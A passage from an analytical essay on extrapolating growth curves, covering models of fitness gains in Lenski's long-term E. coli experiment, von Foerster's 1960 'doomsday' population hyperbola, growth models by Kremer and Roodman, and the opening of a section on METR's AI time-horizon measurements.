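Both curves extend a record of bacteria getting better at competing for glucose. An analyst could not have predicted from the first 30,000 generations of that record that one population, Ara−3, would gain a second food source, or when. Dropping Ara−3 was reasonable because the standard test no longer worked on it, but doing so removed the experiment's largest sudden change from the data. The smoothness of the average therefore depends partly on which populations researchers can still measure.

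Barrick describes a less dramatic departure in another population, which had split into two types by generation 6,000. One grows better on glucose, while the other survives and scavenges better once the glucose runs out. Each has an advantage when it is rare, so the two have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. He considers average fitness predictable for a typical population, but says both departures would have been hard to predict.

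### A test at generation 82,500

The experiment moved to Barrick's laboratory in Texas in 2022 and returned to Michigan State in 2025. Barrick reports in *Return of the coli* (2025) that the team restarted it at generation 82,000 on 10 September and froze samples from generation 82,500 that November. At the usual rate and without further interruptions, the populations would be close to generation 85,000 by December 2026.

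Published measurements of average fitness appear to stop at generation 60,000. When the laboratory froze its 80,000-generation samples in August 2024, Barrick's list of questions that still needed research included which population was fittest on glucose. Contamination had left two populations behind the others by then, but the 2015 test had excluded both, along with a third, so researchers could repeat that test on the same nine populations.

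The table shows each curve's predictions. The logarithm and the first sum of two hyperbolas are the alternatives compared earlier with the 2013 power law, and the second sum is the curve with a ceiling of about 2.5.

| Curve | Ceiling | Gain, 40,000 to 60,000 | Gain, 60,000 to 82,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 hyperbola | 1.70 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| First sum of two hyperbolas | 1.96 | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Logarithm | None | 3.6% | 2.7% |
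| 2013 power law | None | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Second sum of two hyperbolas | 2.50 | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Fink and Manhart's power law | None | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Observed | | 5.1% | Not yet published |

If the populations varied as much as they did in 2015, the average gain would have a standard error of about half a percentage point. With that precision, the test would easily distinguish the 2013 hyperbola's predicted 0.8% from the 2013 power law's 3.1%, and it would have a fair chance of distinguishing 3.1% from 4.3%. It could not distinguish 2.5% from 2.7%, or 4.3% from 4.4%, even though only one curve in each of these pairs has a ceiling.

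## What produces the curve: models of evolution with and without a fitness ceiling

With fitness measurements alone, researchers may need decades to distinguish a distant ceiling from no ceiling. A model of how mutations produce the curve could help, because a well-supported mechanism without a limit would be a reason to trust the power law beyond the data. But several mechanisms produce almost the same curve, and some of them have a ceiling.

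### From the benefit of a mutation to the shape of the curve

Suppose beneficial mutations arise at a constant rate and each gives its carrier a proportional advantage s. Most new mutations disappear by chance while they are rare, partly because each day's transfer leaves 99% of the cells behind. The probability that a mutation escapes this early loss is roughly proportional to s. If it escapes and no competing mutation overtakes it, it spreads through the whole population (fixation), and average fitness rises by a factor of 1 + s.

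A mutation with half the benefit is half as likely to fix, and it adds half as much when it does. Halving every benefit therefore cuts the rate of adaptation to a quarter:

d(ln w)/dt = ks²

where w is relative fitness and k depends on how often beneficial mutations arise. The shape of the curve depends on how s changes as w rises.

One possibility is that s is proportional to w^(−g), so that benefits shrink as a power of fitness. If k absorbs the size of the initial benefit, then:

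d(ln w)/dt = kw^(−2g)

d(w^(2g))/dt = 2gk

w = (1 + 2gkt)^(1/(2g))

This is the power law, with an exponent of 1/(2g). It has no ceiling because benefits keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

Another possibility is that there is a peak at a fitness of 1 + a, and that the benefit of a mutation is proportional to the remaining distance D = 1 + a − w. Here it is simplest to treat the benefit as an amount added to w, so that dw/dt = kD². The distance then shrinks at the rate kD², which means that 1/D grows at the constant rate k:

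1/D = 1/a + kt

w = 1 + at/(t + b), where b = 1/(ak)

This is the saturating hyperbola. The two derivations differ mainly in whether the benefit reaches zero at some finite fitness, which is hard to measure directly. If g is 6, benefits halve each time fitness rises by 12%, and at a fitness of 1.7 they are about 4% of their original size, which an experimenter could easily mistake for zero.

### The mechanism proposed in 2013

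Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski proposed that two processes together produce their power law. The first is diminishing-returns epistasis, in which a beneficial mutation helps less when its carrier is already fitter. (Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on the other mutations present.) The second is clonal interference. The bacteria in the experiment reproduce asexually, so beneficial mutations that arise in different cells cannot combine. Instead, the lineages carrying them compete, and most die out.

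In the model, the benefits of new mutations follow an exponential distribution, so most are small and few are large. Each time a mutation with benefit s fixes, the mean benefit of the mutations still available is divided by 1 + gs. Wiser's estimate of g is 6.0 (95% interval 5.3 to 6.9). The first mutation to fix typically has a benefit of about 0.1, so it cuts the mean benefit to 1/1.6, or about 63%, of its initial value. Over many small steps, this rule makes the mean benefit proportional to w^(−g), which leads to the power law.

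Clonal interference changes c in (1 + ct)^p, which sets how quickly the population moves along this curve, but does not change the exponent p. The model therefore has no ceiling entirely because of the rule for diminishing returns, which the team chose. They also estimated g from the fitness curve, so that curve cannot be used to test the rule independently.

The model predicts that populations with higher mutation rates adapt faster. One test used populations whose mutation rates had risen about a hundredfold. Three of them acquired their high rates early and had fitness measurements to at least generation 30,000. At 28 of 31 time points from generation 5,000 onwards, their average fitness was higher than that of the six populations with the ancestral rate.

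This confirms the direction of the prediction, but the team set the size of the predicted effect by adjusting the ancestral rate of beneficial mutations. The best-fitting value was 1.7 per million cells per generation, with an interval from 0.25 to 61 per million. The same g worked for both groups, which mildly supports the model. But almost any model in which populations have to wait for beneficial mutations would predict faster adaptation at higher mutation rates, even one in which those mutations eventually run out.

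Another test used bacteria that Khan and colleagues engineered in 2011, with one strain for each of the 32 possible combinations of the first five mutations to fix in one population. Three of the mutations helped less in fitter bacteria, and fitting the model's rule to each gave g values of 2.9, 3.1 and 7.2. Of the other two, one had almost no effect and one helped more in fitter bacteria.

Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, object that these measurements cannot support the 2013 rule, because the rule cannot hold for every individual mutation. Suppose two mutations have benefits A and B in the ancestor, on a scale where gains add and the ancestor's fitness is zero. Suppose every benefit is multiplied by the same factor f(x) once the bacteria reach fitness x. A cell that gains the mutation worth A first ends up at A + B·f(A),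 while a cell that gains the other first ends up at B + A·f(B). Both cells have the same genome, so the two sums must be equal. They are equal for all A and B only if f(x) = 1 − x/C for some constant C.

If benefits shrink, this formula makes them proportional to the distance from a peak at C, which is the rule that produces the saturating hyperbola. The only diminishing-returns rule that can apply uniformly to every mutation therefore has a ceiling, and its curve fits the data badly. The 2013 rule can still describe the average benefit of the mutations available at a given fitness, with individual mutations departing from it. Good and Desai also looked at the benefit each of Khan's five mutations had when it arose and found no decline from the first to the fifth, but five noisy values are weak evidence either way.

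### A bounded model that fits

Good and Desai asked which mechanisms could produce the LTEE's fitness curve if evolution in the model were as random as it is in the flasks. They used the six populations that had complete readings and had kept the ancestral mutation rate. For each mechanism they tried many parameter values, simulated 18 populations at each, averaged groups of six drawn from them, and added measurement noise.

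Lasting differences between populations give neighbouring readings shared errors. Unlike ordinary curve fitting, this method accounts for those differences, but it still treats measurement errors as independent.

Good and Desai measured fitness by the difference in growth per generation instead of the ratio. On this scale gains are additive, and the counterpart of the 2013 power law is a logarithm. They summarised each fit with a posterior predictive p-value, which is roughly the share of simulated experiments that stray from the model's average at least as far as the real one does. A value near zero suggests that the model is wrong. A high value gives no grounds for rejecting the model, which could still be wrong.

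The 2013 mechanism had a p-value of about 0.9. The rule that produces the simple hyperbola had a p-value below 0.001, even with clonal interference included. But the "finite sites" model, which has a ceiling like the hyperbola, also had a p-value of about 0.9.

The finite-sites model starts with a fixed list of possible improvements. Each can happen only once, and its benefit never changes, so fitness cannot exceed the ancestor's fitness plus the sum of all the benefits. Large improvements tend to fix first because they are more likely to survive while rare, so progress slows even though no mutation affects any other.

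In the simplest version, without clonal interference, an improvement with benefit s fixes at a rate rs, where r depends on the population size and the mutation rate. The chance that it has not yet fixed by time t is e^(−rst), so it contributes rs²e^(−rst) to the average rate of adaptation. The shape of the curve depends on how many improvements of each size are available at the start.

If the sizes follow an exponential distribution, the curve slows down too sharply to match the data. Good and Desai found that a list with many more small improvements works. In this list, the number of improvements of size s is proportional to s^(−2)e^(−s/σ), where σ sets the scale of the larger benefits and the smallest benefit is εσ. The factor s^(−2) cancels the s² in the rate of adaptation, and adding up all the contributions gives a rate proportional to:

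e^(−ε(1 + ct))/(1 + ct), where c = rσ

For the power law (1 + ct)^p, the corresponding rate is pc/(1 + ct). With the finite list, the rate is therefore the power law's rate multiplied by e^(−ε(1 + ct)), a factor that stays close to 1 until t approaches 1/(εc). After that, even the smallest improvements begin to run out.

The table applies this formula to the 2013 power law, with p = 0.0950, c = 0.00515 and ε = 0.0001. The resulting curve has a ceiling of 2.27.

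| Generation | Power law | Finite list |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.695 | 1.691 |
| 286,000 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 2 million | 2.41 | 2.23 |
| 2.5 billion | 4.74 | 2.27 |

At generation 50,000 the two curves differ by 0.004, far less than the measurement error. Even at generation 286,000 they differ by only about 0.03. The finite-list model also predicts a gain of 3.8% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, almost the same as the power law's 3.9%.

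The ceiling is close to arbitrary. Making ε ten times smaller raises it from 2.27 to 2.83 and brings the curve even closer to the power law over the observed range. The list of possible improvements is not obviously too long for a real genome. If σ were 0.1, the list would need about 9,500 improvements, the smallest with a benefit of one in 100,000, while the *E. coli* genome has more than four million base pairs.

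With a free choice of the list, the model can reproduce a wide range of steadily slowing curves, so its good fit is not evidence that bacteria have such a list. But the fit does undermine the argument that a power law's success in fitting the data shows fitness has no ceiling.

### Counting mutations as well as fitness

Models that predict the same fitness gains can predict different numbers of mutations, and genome sequences show the actual number. By generation 40,000, a typical cell from a population with the ancestral mutation rate carried about 60 mutations. Good and Desai estimated that fewer than 30 of these could be neutral, meaning that they had no effect on fitness and spread by chance or alongside beneficial ones. Most of the 60 were therefore probably beneficial. About half of the mutations accumulated after generation 10,000, when fitness was rising much more slowly.

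From the start, the 2013 model predicted fewer mutations than were observed. Wiser reports that it predicts about 13 fixations by generation 20,000, while sequenced cells from two populations carried 45 to 50 mutations. Neutral mutations seem too rare to explain the difference. Allowing several beneficial mutations to spread together raised the prediction only to about 14. Wiser and his co-authors suspected that part of the difference came from insertions and deletions, which can occur at much higher rates than changes to single DNA letters. They concluded that their model could not predict the overall pace of genome evolution.

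Good and Desai tested the shape of the count over time as well as its size. The predicted shapes are easiest to see in the simple case without clonal interference:

- In the finite-sites model with the list described above, small improvements are so numerous that they keep fixing at a nearly constant rate. The count rises in a straight line while fitness slows down.
- Under the 2013 rule, the rate of fixation is proportional to the mean benefit, while the rate of adaptation is proportional to its square. If adaptation slows as 1/(1 + ct), fixation slows only as the square root of that, and the count grows roughly as the square root of time.
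- In an "uncorrelated landscape", every new genotype gets a fitness drawn at random from the same distribution, whatever its parent's fitness was. If that distribution is exponential, improvements get rarer but not smaller, so the count grows in proportion to fitness. Good and Desai's fitted constants imply only about seven beneficial mutations by generation 50,000.

The uncorrelated landscape clearly produces too few mutations. The simple finite-sites model also fails, because the observed count bends downwards after generation 10,000 instead of following a straight line. Both models still failed when Good and Desai simulated them with clonal interference and added neutral mutations at the permitted rate that fitted best.

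The 2013 mechanism did better, but its original version could match the count only if mutations with benefits above 1% made up more than a quarter of all single-letter mutations, which is implausible. Good and Desai rejected that version too. They then removed the largest benefits from the exponential distribution, which lowered the required mutation rates to more realistic values. They did not reject this modified version, although it still predicted slightly too few mutations early on and too many later.

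A more flexible bounded model has also not been ruled out. Some improvements are larger targets for mutation than others. Many different mutations can disable a gene, for example, while only one may make a particular change to a protein. The simple finite-sites model treats every improvement as an equally easy target. Good and Desai showed that a finite list of improvements can reproduce both the fitness curve and the mutation count of the 2013 mechanism if larger benefits have proportionally larger targets and the list contains the right mix of sizes. They derived this for the case without clonal interference.

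| Model | Ceiling | Fit to fitness | Beneficial mutations over time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit proportional to distance from a peak | Yes | Poor | Not needed for the test | Rejected |
| Finite list, equal targets | Yes | Good | Straight line | Rejected |
| Uncorrelated landscape | No | Good | Logarithm | Rejected |
| 2013 mechanism, original | No | Good | Roughly a square root | Rejected |
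| 2013 mechanism, largest benefits removed | No | Good | Roughly a square root | Survived |
| Finite list, unequal targets | Yes | Can match the 2013 mechanism | Can match the 2013 mechanism | Not ruled out |

Counting mutations therefore ruled out several specific models but did not settle whether fitness has a ceiling. Good and Desai were wary of the flexible finite-list model because it can easily overfit. This is a fair reason not to use it for predictions, but it does not make a ceiling less likely.

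The data behind the count were also limited in 2014. All the sequenced cells from generations 2,000 to 20,000 came from one population, those from generation 30,000 came from another, and only generation 40,000 had cells from six. If the first population accumulated mutations unusually quickly, some of the downward bend could reflect a difference between populations rather than a change over time.

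### Two epochs instead of one curve

Most of the slowdown happened early. Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came in the first 5,000 generations, so a single curve fitted to the whole record depends heavily on that period. Good and Desai therefore asked whether the later data, taken alone, showed any slowdown.

One model assumes that the supply of beneficial mutations never changes. It was fitted only to the last 40,000 generations and leaves the first 10,000 unexplained. Fitness then rises in a straight line, by about 0.2% per thousand generations, while each population gains about 1.1 mutations per thousand generations. A typical fixed mutation therefore raises fitness by about 0.2%.

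This two-epoch account fitted nearly as well as diminishing returns, with a p-value of about 0.9. The small difference disappeared when Good and Desai used only the last 35,000 generations. On this view, the ancestor had a few large and perhaps peculiar opportunities to improve, and after using them, the bacteria improved steadily through many small steps.

On the ratio scale, the straight line predicts a gain of about 5.5% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and a power law with an exponent of 0.083, the average for these six populations, predicts about 3.4%. The later fitness test measured an average gain of 4.7% for the same six. Six populations are too few to distinguish a straight line from a slowly flattening curve over so short a stretch.

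Fitness cannot keep rising in a straight line indefinitely, though. If it did, the bacteria would divide about every half second after 2.5 billion generations. The gains must eventually slow again, but the two-epoch account does not show when, or whether fitness would then level off. The account removes one argument for a nearby ceiling, since the recent data show little sign that fitness is approaching one. It also weakens the case for extrapolating the power law, because much of that curve's shape may come from an early phase that has ended.

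### Slowing curves from other causes

Fitness gains can also slow because of the experiment's design. In *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment*, González Casanova, Kurt and colleagues (2015) study a model in which each successful mutation adds the same amount to the bacteria's reproduction rate, and beneficial mutations never interfere with each other. Fitness still rises more and more slowly, because the glucose supply is the same every day.

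If a population reproduces at rate w, it takes a time of ln(100)/w to grow a hundredfold and use up the glucose. A mutant that reproduces faster by a fixed amount has less time to exploit its advantage as the whole population speeds up. Its benefit per day is proportional to 1/w, and so is its chance of fixing. Each fixation still adds the same amount to w, so:

dw/dt = k/w

w = (1 + 2kt)^(1/2)

This is a power law with an exponent of 1/2. González Casanova and colleagues prove that fitness in their model approaches this curve as the population becomes very large, if beneficial mutations are rare enough not to overlap.

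The effect is real but too weak to explain the data by itself. In *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment*, Baake, González Casanova and colleagues (2018) find that the curve bends too little to match the LTEE. For example, a square-root curve that reaches a fitness of 1.695 at generation 50,000 is at only 1.17 at generation 10,000, compared with 1.46 for the fitted power law.

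Adding direct diminishing returns solves this problem. If each mutation adds an amount proportional to w^(−q), the exponent becomes 1/(2(1 + q)), and a q of about 4.3 gives the exponent of 0.095 that Wiser's group found. So the shorter growth period accounts for a small part of what the 2013 model attributes to epistasis, and a power law can arise without clonal interference. Both models lack a ceiling because they assume new beneficial mutations will always be available.

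*Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* derives logarithmic growth without modelling mutations in detail. Suppose a population tries random variants and improves only when one beats every previous variant. The t-th independent draw has a 1/t chance of being the highest so far, and adding up these chances gives about ln(t) records, on average, after t draws. If each record improves fitness by the same amount, fitness rises with the logarithm of time.

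The model has no fitness ceiling because it assumes equal improvements. Records occur equally often for any continuous distribution of draws. A distribution confined between 0 and 1 still produces about ln(t) records, but the improvements must shrink because their total cannot exceed 1. Record-breaking mutations could therefore keep occurring even if fitness had a ceiling.

The paper accepts that logarithmic growth cannot continue forever and suggests a bounded replacement, f = f₀(1 − e^(−αt)), with α close to zero. As printed, this curve starts out as a straight line in t. It resembles a logarithm only if t stands for the logarithm of time, in which case the formula becomes:

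f = f₀(1 − t^(−α))

With α = 0.01, this curve is only about 5% below the corresponding logarithm at t = 50,000. Its ceiling is f₀, but it reaches half that height only at t = 2^100, or about 10^30. A ceiling that remote would not affect any forecast anyone could check.

Power laws also appear in non-biological systems. Wiser's dissertation includes experiments in Avida, software in which self-copying programs mutate and compete. In both the simplest and the most complex environments he tested, fitness followed the same kind of power law as in the LTEE. He suggests that this power law may be a general feature of evolving systems.

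The simplest environment offers no rewards for performing tasks, so programs there presumably improve mainly by copying themselves more efficiently. Copying always takes some minimum number of steps, which should put a ceiling on fitness. If so, the power law fits in that environment despite the ceiling because the programs were still far from it.

### Evidence from later genomes

*Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues, 2016) improved on the mutation counts that Good and Desai had by analysing a larger set of genomes, 264 from all twelve populations. In populations with the ancestral mutation rate, the data supported a model in which neutral mutations accumulate steadily while beneficial ones accumulate ever more slowly. Most of the mutations that fixed were beneficial.

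This makes the downward bend in the count of beneficial mutations more credible, since the count for the early generations no longer depends on a single population. Both the 2013 mechanism and a finite list with unequal targets predict this bend, so the larger dataset does not settle whether there is a ceiling.

Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations*, sequenced mixed samples of each population every 500 generations. They found beneficial mutations competing with each other throughout the experiment, including late on, when fitness was rising slowly. This is good evidence that the populations had not reached a peak where no improvements remained. It is weaker evidence on whether there is a distant ceiling, because a long but finite list of small improvements would also keep many mutations in competition.

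They also found that the genes under selection changed over time, partly because earlier mutations changed how beneficial later ones were. This counts against the literal finite-sites model, in which the possible improvements and their benefits stay fixed. If some mutations make new improvements possible, these can partly replace the ones already used. Fitness could still have a ceiling, but adding up the improvements available to the ancestor would not show where it is.

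The most direct approach is to measure the supply of beneficial mutations. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) inserted DNA into genes across the genomes of ancestral and evolved bacteria and measured how the insertions affected fitness. The share of harmful insertions changed little between the ancestor and the evolved bacteria, but large benefits became much rarer, and the genes in which an insertion helped also changed.

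These results confirm that the supply of large improvements shrinks as the bacteria adapt, which researchers had previously inferred mostly from the slowing fitness curve. Both diminishing returns and a finite list predict this decline. The measurements also miss much of the evidence about a ceiling, because an insertion usually disables a gene and cannot show how much the bacteria might gain from subtler changes to a protein. Good and Desai estimate that typical benefits in the later part of the experiment are around 0.1 to 0.2%, below what most fitness tests can detect. A population with thousands of such improvements left could therefore look nearly the same in this kind of experiment as one with almost none.

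## World population and the 1960 curve that reached infinity in November 2026

Unlike the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, world population long grew faster as it got larger. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted the population record with a diverging hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They put the date in the title of their paper in *Science*, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". About 8.3 billion people were alive when that day passed.

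### Twenty-four estimates and one equation

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this equation by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

In the usual models of animal populations, crowding lowers the growth rate and the population levels off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they can communicate. They can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population itself:

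(1/N) dN/dt = cN

d(1/N)/dt = −c

N = 1/(c(T − t))

If the percentage growth rate is proportional to population N, 1/N falls in a straight line, and N becomes infinite when that line reaches zero at time T. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" let the growth rate vary as N^(1/k) and estimated k from the data as 0.99, close to the value of 1 that gives a straight line.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot considered the extrapolation modest because, counting from year 0, 2026 was only 4% beyond their last observation. But their curve rises about tenfold between 1958 and 2020, as much as it had between about 1320 and 1958. They also calculated that the curve, extended backwards, gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

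The curve also does not fit the early centuries well by later estimates. It gives 95 million people for the year 1, while the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) lists 170 million. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), Yakovenko finds that a single hyperbola fits only from about 1700, when growth became roughly four times as fast as the earlier trend implied.

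### The objections of 1961

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as the latest "to cry extinction of the human race". *Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper, and its authors were still defending it there in 1962, according to the list in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) summarises the criticisms of the paper as its exotic prediction, its lack of a supporting model and the "suspicious simplicity" of its equation.

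The paper's subtitle made the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. The authors wanted to show that this growth must not continue, and they called for reducing the average number of children per family to slightly more than two. They chose a Friday the 13th, which was also von Foerster's birthday, as a joke.

When critics complained that the curve had no model behind it, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot pointed to communication, which demographers had left out of their forecasts. Communication was a possible mechanism, but the three had assumed its effect on growth rather than derived it, and 24 world population totals could not show whether it was the cause.

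The 1960 paper took the small scatter of the population data around its curve as evidence that technology had always kept pace with the number of people. It expected this to continue for at least three more generations, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Technology did keep pace, but the paper also assumed that people who could feed more children would go on having them, and they did not.

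### Ahead of the curve, then far below it

The table compares the 1960 equation, evaluated at each calendar year, with current United Nations estimates.

| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Population relative to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 13% above |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 10% below |
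| 2020 | 26.56 | 7.89 | 70% below |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too low. A 1975 letter in *Science* was titled "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Umpleby's 1987 letter was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the 1960 paper and its predicted doomsday. The curve overtook population at about that time.

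The forecast is too high even allowing for the margin of error on the date. If the singularity is moved 5.5 years later and the other constants are left unchanged, the curve still gives about 15 billion people in 2020.

Growth rates showed the departure from the curve much earlier than totals did. In Kremer's table, population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, against 1.6% on the curve. In the 1970s both figures were about 1.9%. In the 1980s actual growth was 1.8%, against 2.4% on the curve. When Umpleby wrote in 1987, population was still above the curve only because it had grown faster than the curve in earlier years. A held-out test that scored only the totals would have favoured the hyperbola for years after its mechanism had stopped working.

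### Falling birth rates

The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*) and had halved by 2020. It is now about 0.84%. Death rates fell first, which produced the surge of the 1950s and 1960s, and then birth rates fell too. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition.

Kremer lists several reasons why higher incomes can lower fertility. When wages rise, parents give up more income by spending time raising children, especially if women's wages rise relative to men's. Parents also invest more in each child's education, and transfers between generations change. But at low incomes, extra income mostly led to more surviving children. The effect of income on population growth therefore reversed at an income level that most of the world had not reached before 1960.

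There was a hint of this reversal in the separate figures for rich and poor countries, but not in the world totals. Population growth in rich countries slowed from about 1.0% a year between 1850 and 1900 to 0.8% between 1900 and 1950. In poor countries it rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the world total kept accelerating. An analyst with those figures might have suspected that the acceleration would end as poor countries grew richer, but the hyperbola did not include income.

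### A singularity that moves

If population follows a simple diverging hyperbola, the time left before it reaches infinity is 1 divided by the current growth rate, so at 2% a year, 50 years remain. Von Hoerner's 1975 estimate, which *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) revisits, was 54 years from 1972, which gives 2026, the same year as the 1960 curve.

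By the same rule, the peak growth rate of 1968 implies an infinite population in about 2016, while today's rate implies one in about 2145. The predicted date has moved more than a century later in under sixty years. Like the bacteria's rising ceilings, this shift is a sign that the functional form is wrong.

Fits to the whole record can hide this drift because the older data keep the fitted date from moving much. Yakovenko's hyperbola for 1700 to 2000 becomes infinite in 2030, and he treats this as close confirmation of the 1960 result. He dates the departure from the curve to the 21st century. Yet his published constants give 8.5 billion people in 2000, 38% more than the UN estimate. The gap looks small on his graph because he plots the reciprocal of population, 1/N, which puts large populations close together near zero.

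The date also depends on the exponent. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko reports that when they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000, the best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A later date can make up for a higher exponent, so a good fit provides little evidence for either value alone.

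Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as a transition to a new kind of behaviour. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reads the 1960 paper similarly, as implying that the old pattern of growth was about to end. This reading is more sensible than expecting an infinite population, but it overstates how informative the equation was. The equation implied that the pattern would end by 2026 at the latest, but not that growth would peak in 1968 or that births would fall rather than deaths rise.

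The 1960 curve implies biologically impossible growth years before it reaches infinity. Even if nobody died, a population could not grow faster than its birth rate, and national birth rates have rarely exceeded 5% a year. The curve requires annual growth of 5% by 2007 and 14% by 2020. Anyone using such a curve can check when its growth rate becomes impossible, which happens well before its total does.

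Yakovenko's formula replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. It adds a term that stops 1/N, where N is population, from reaching zero. This term guarantees a peak, but it comes from a mathematical technique in physics and does not account for births. The UN's figure for 2026 is already slightly above 8.23 billion, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank data, which are somewhat lower. The UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

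An approximation can also fail near a singularity without growth being slower as a result. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) obtains the hyperbola by simplifying an equation in which the growth rate rises exponentially with population. The simplification is accurate only while its correction term is small, so it becomes inaccurate as the population nears the singularity. But under the full equation, the population grows even faster and reaches infinity sooner. Predicting what would happen instead requires knowing which neglected factor becomes important.

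### Kremer's inventors

Kremer gave self-reinforcing growth an economic basis. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. More people then produce more inventions. If each invention improves technology by a fixed proportion, then:

growth rate of technology = gp

where p is population and g is research productivity per person. He also assumed, following Malthus, that population expands until income per person falls back to a fixed level. With a fixed amount of land, and α as the exponent on labour in the production function, this gives:

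growth rate of population = gp/(1 − α)

This is von Foerster's simple version, with inventors in place of coalitions.

Kremer tested whether population grows faster when it is larger, using 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population explained 92% of the variation in growth. If growth had kept following that slope after 1990, population would have become infinite about 36 years later, in 2026, the same year as in the 1960 curve.

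Kremer remarks in a footnote that his simplified equation would produce an infinite population if it were not for the demographic transition. In his fuller model, population responds to income at a limited speed. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income per person rises, fertility falls and population growth slows, and population never becomes infinite. Kremer already knew about the slowdown when he built this model, so the model explains it but did not predict it.

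The population data alone were weak evidence that growth had changed. A standard test that weighted periods by their length showed little evidence of a break in 1970, although an unweighted test did show one. Kremer treated the slowdown as different from earlier dips because its cause was rising income rather than war or plague, which he could not have learned from the population series itself.

Kremer's best evidence for the mechanism also comes from outside that series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off several regions from each other. By 1500, the regions' levels of technology ranked in order of land area, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. If size had no effect, this order would arise by chance once in 24 cases. The model matches population densities less well. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needed a feedback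 about six times as strong as he had estimated by regression, and the model then gave the Americas only about a sixth of their estimated density.

### Roodman's world output

Roodman applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He chose output over population because he considers it a better measure of the capacity to innovate, and its growth has slowed less. His model adds random shocks, so it gives a range of possible histories instead of one curve.

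Roodman had hoped that including randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never explodes. Those odds assume the equation is right. Roodman says his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, which is where the 1960 forecast went wrong.

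Roodman also checked the model by fitting it to the data before each date and simulating the next value. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, and four values since 1990 were low relative to the simulations, so the model underestimated the industrial revolution and overestimated recent growth. The recent misses resemble the first signs of trouble in the population data, though Roodman thinks they could also reflect a pause of a century or so.

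He rejects the forecast of infinite output. Innovations take time to spread, and that delay is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, output in his model surges and then collapses. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could either surge or collapse. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the 2047 median and uses it to challenge the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

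Tom Davidson argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that the demographic transition can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed it. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. His post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if new ideas get harder to find, an exponentially growing population yields only exponential growth in output. Growth can keep accelerating if extra output leads to more people, who find more ideas, but rich societies stopped turning extra output into larger families.

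Output can therefore follow Roodman's curve only if something else takes over the role of those extra people. He considers AI the most plausible candidate, but the record of output since 10,000 BCE cannot show whether AI will fill that role, because for nearly all of that time the extra inventors were human.

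## AI time horizons: exponential, S-shaped and diverging curves on the same data

The record of what AI systems can do by themselves is far shorter than the records of population or economic output. The best-known series, from the Berkeley research nonprofit METR, begins in 2019 and measures AI capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

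Most AI benchmarks are scored from 0 to 100%, so any curve through their scores has to level off. A time horizon has no built-in maximum, so it is more useful for judging whether progress is nearing a ceiling. Forecasters rely on it heavily. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

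### From timed tasks to a trend line

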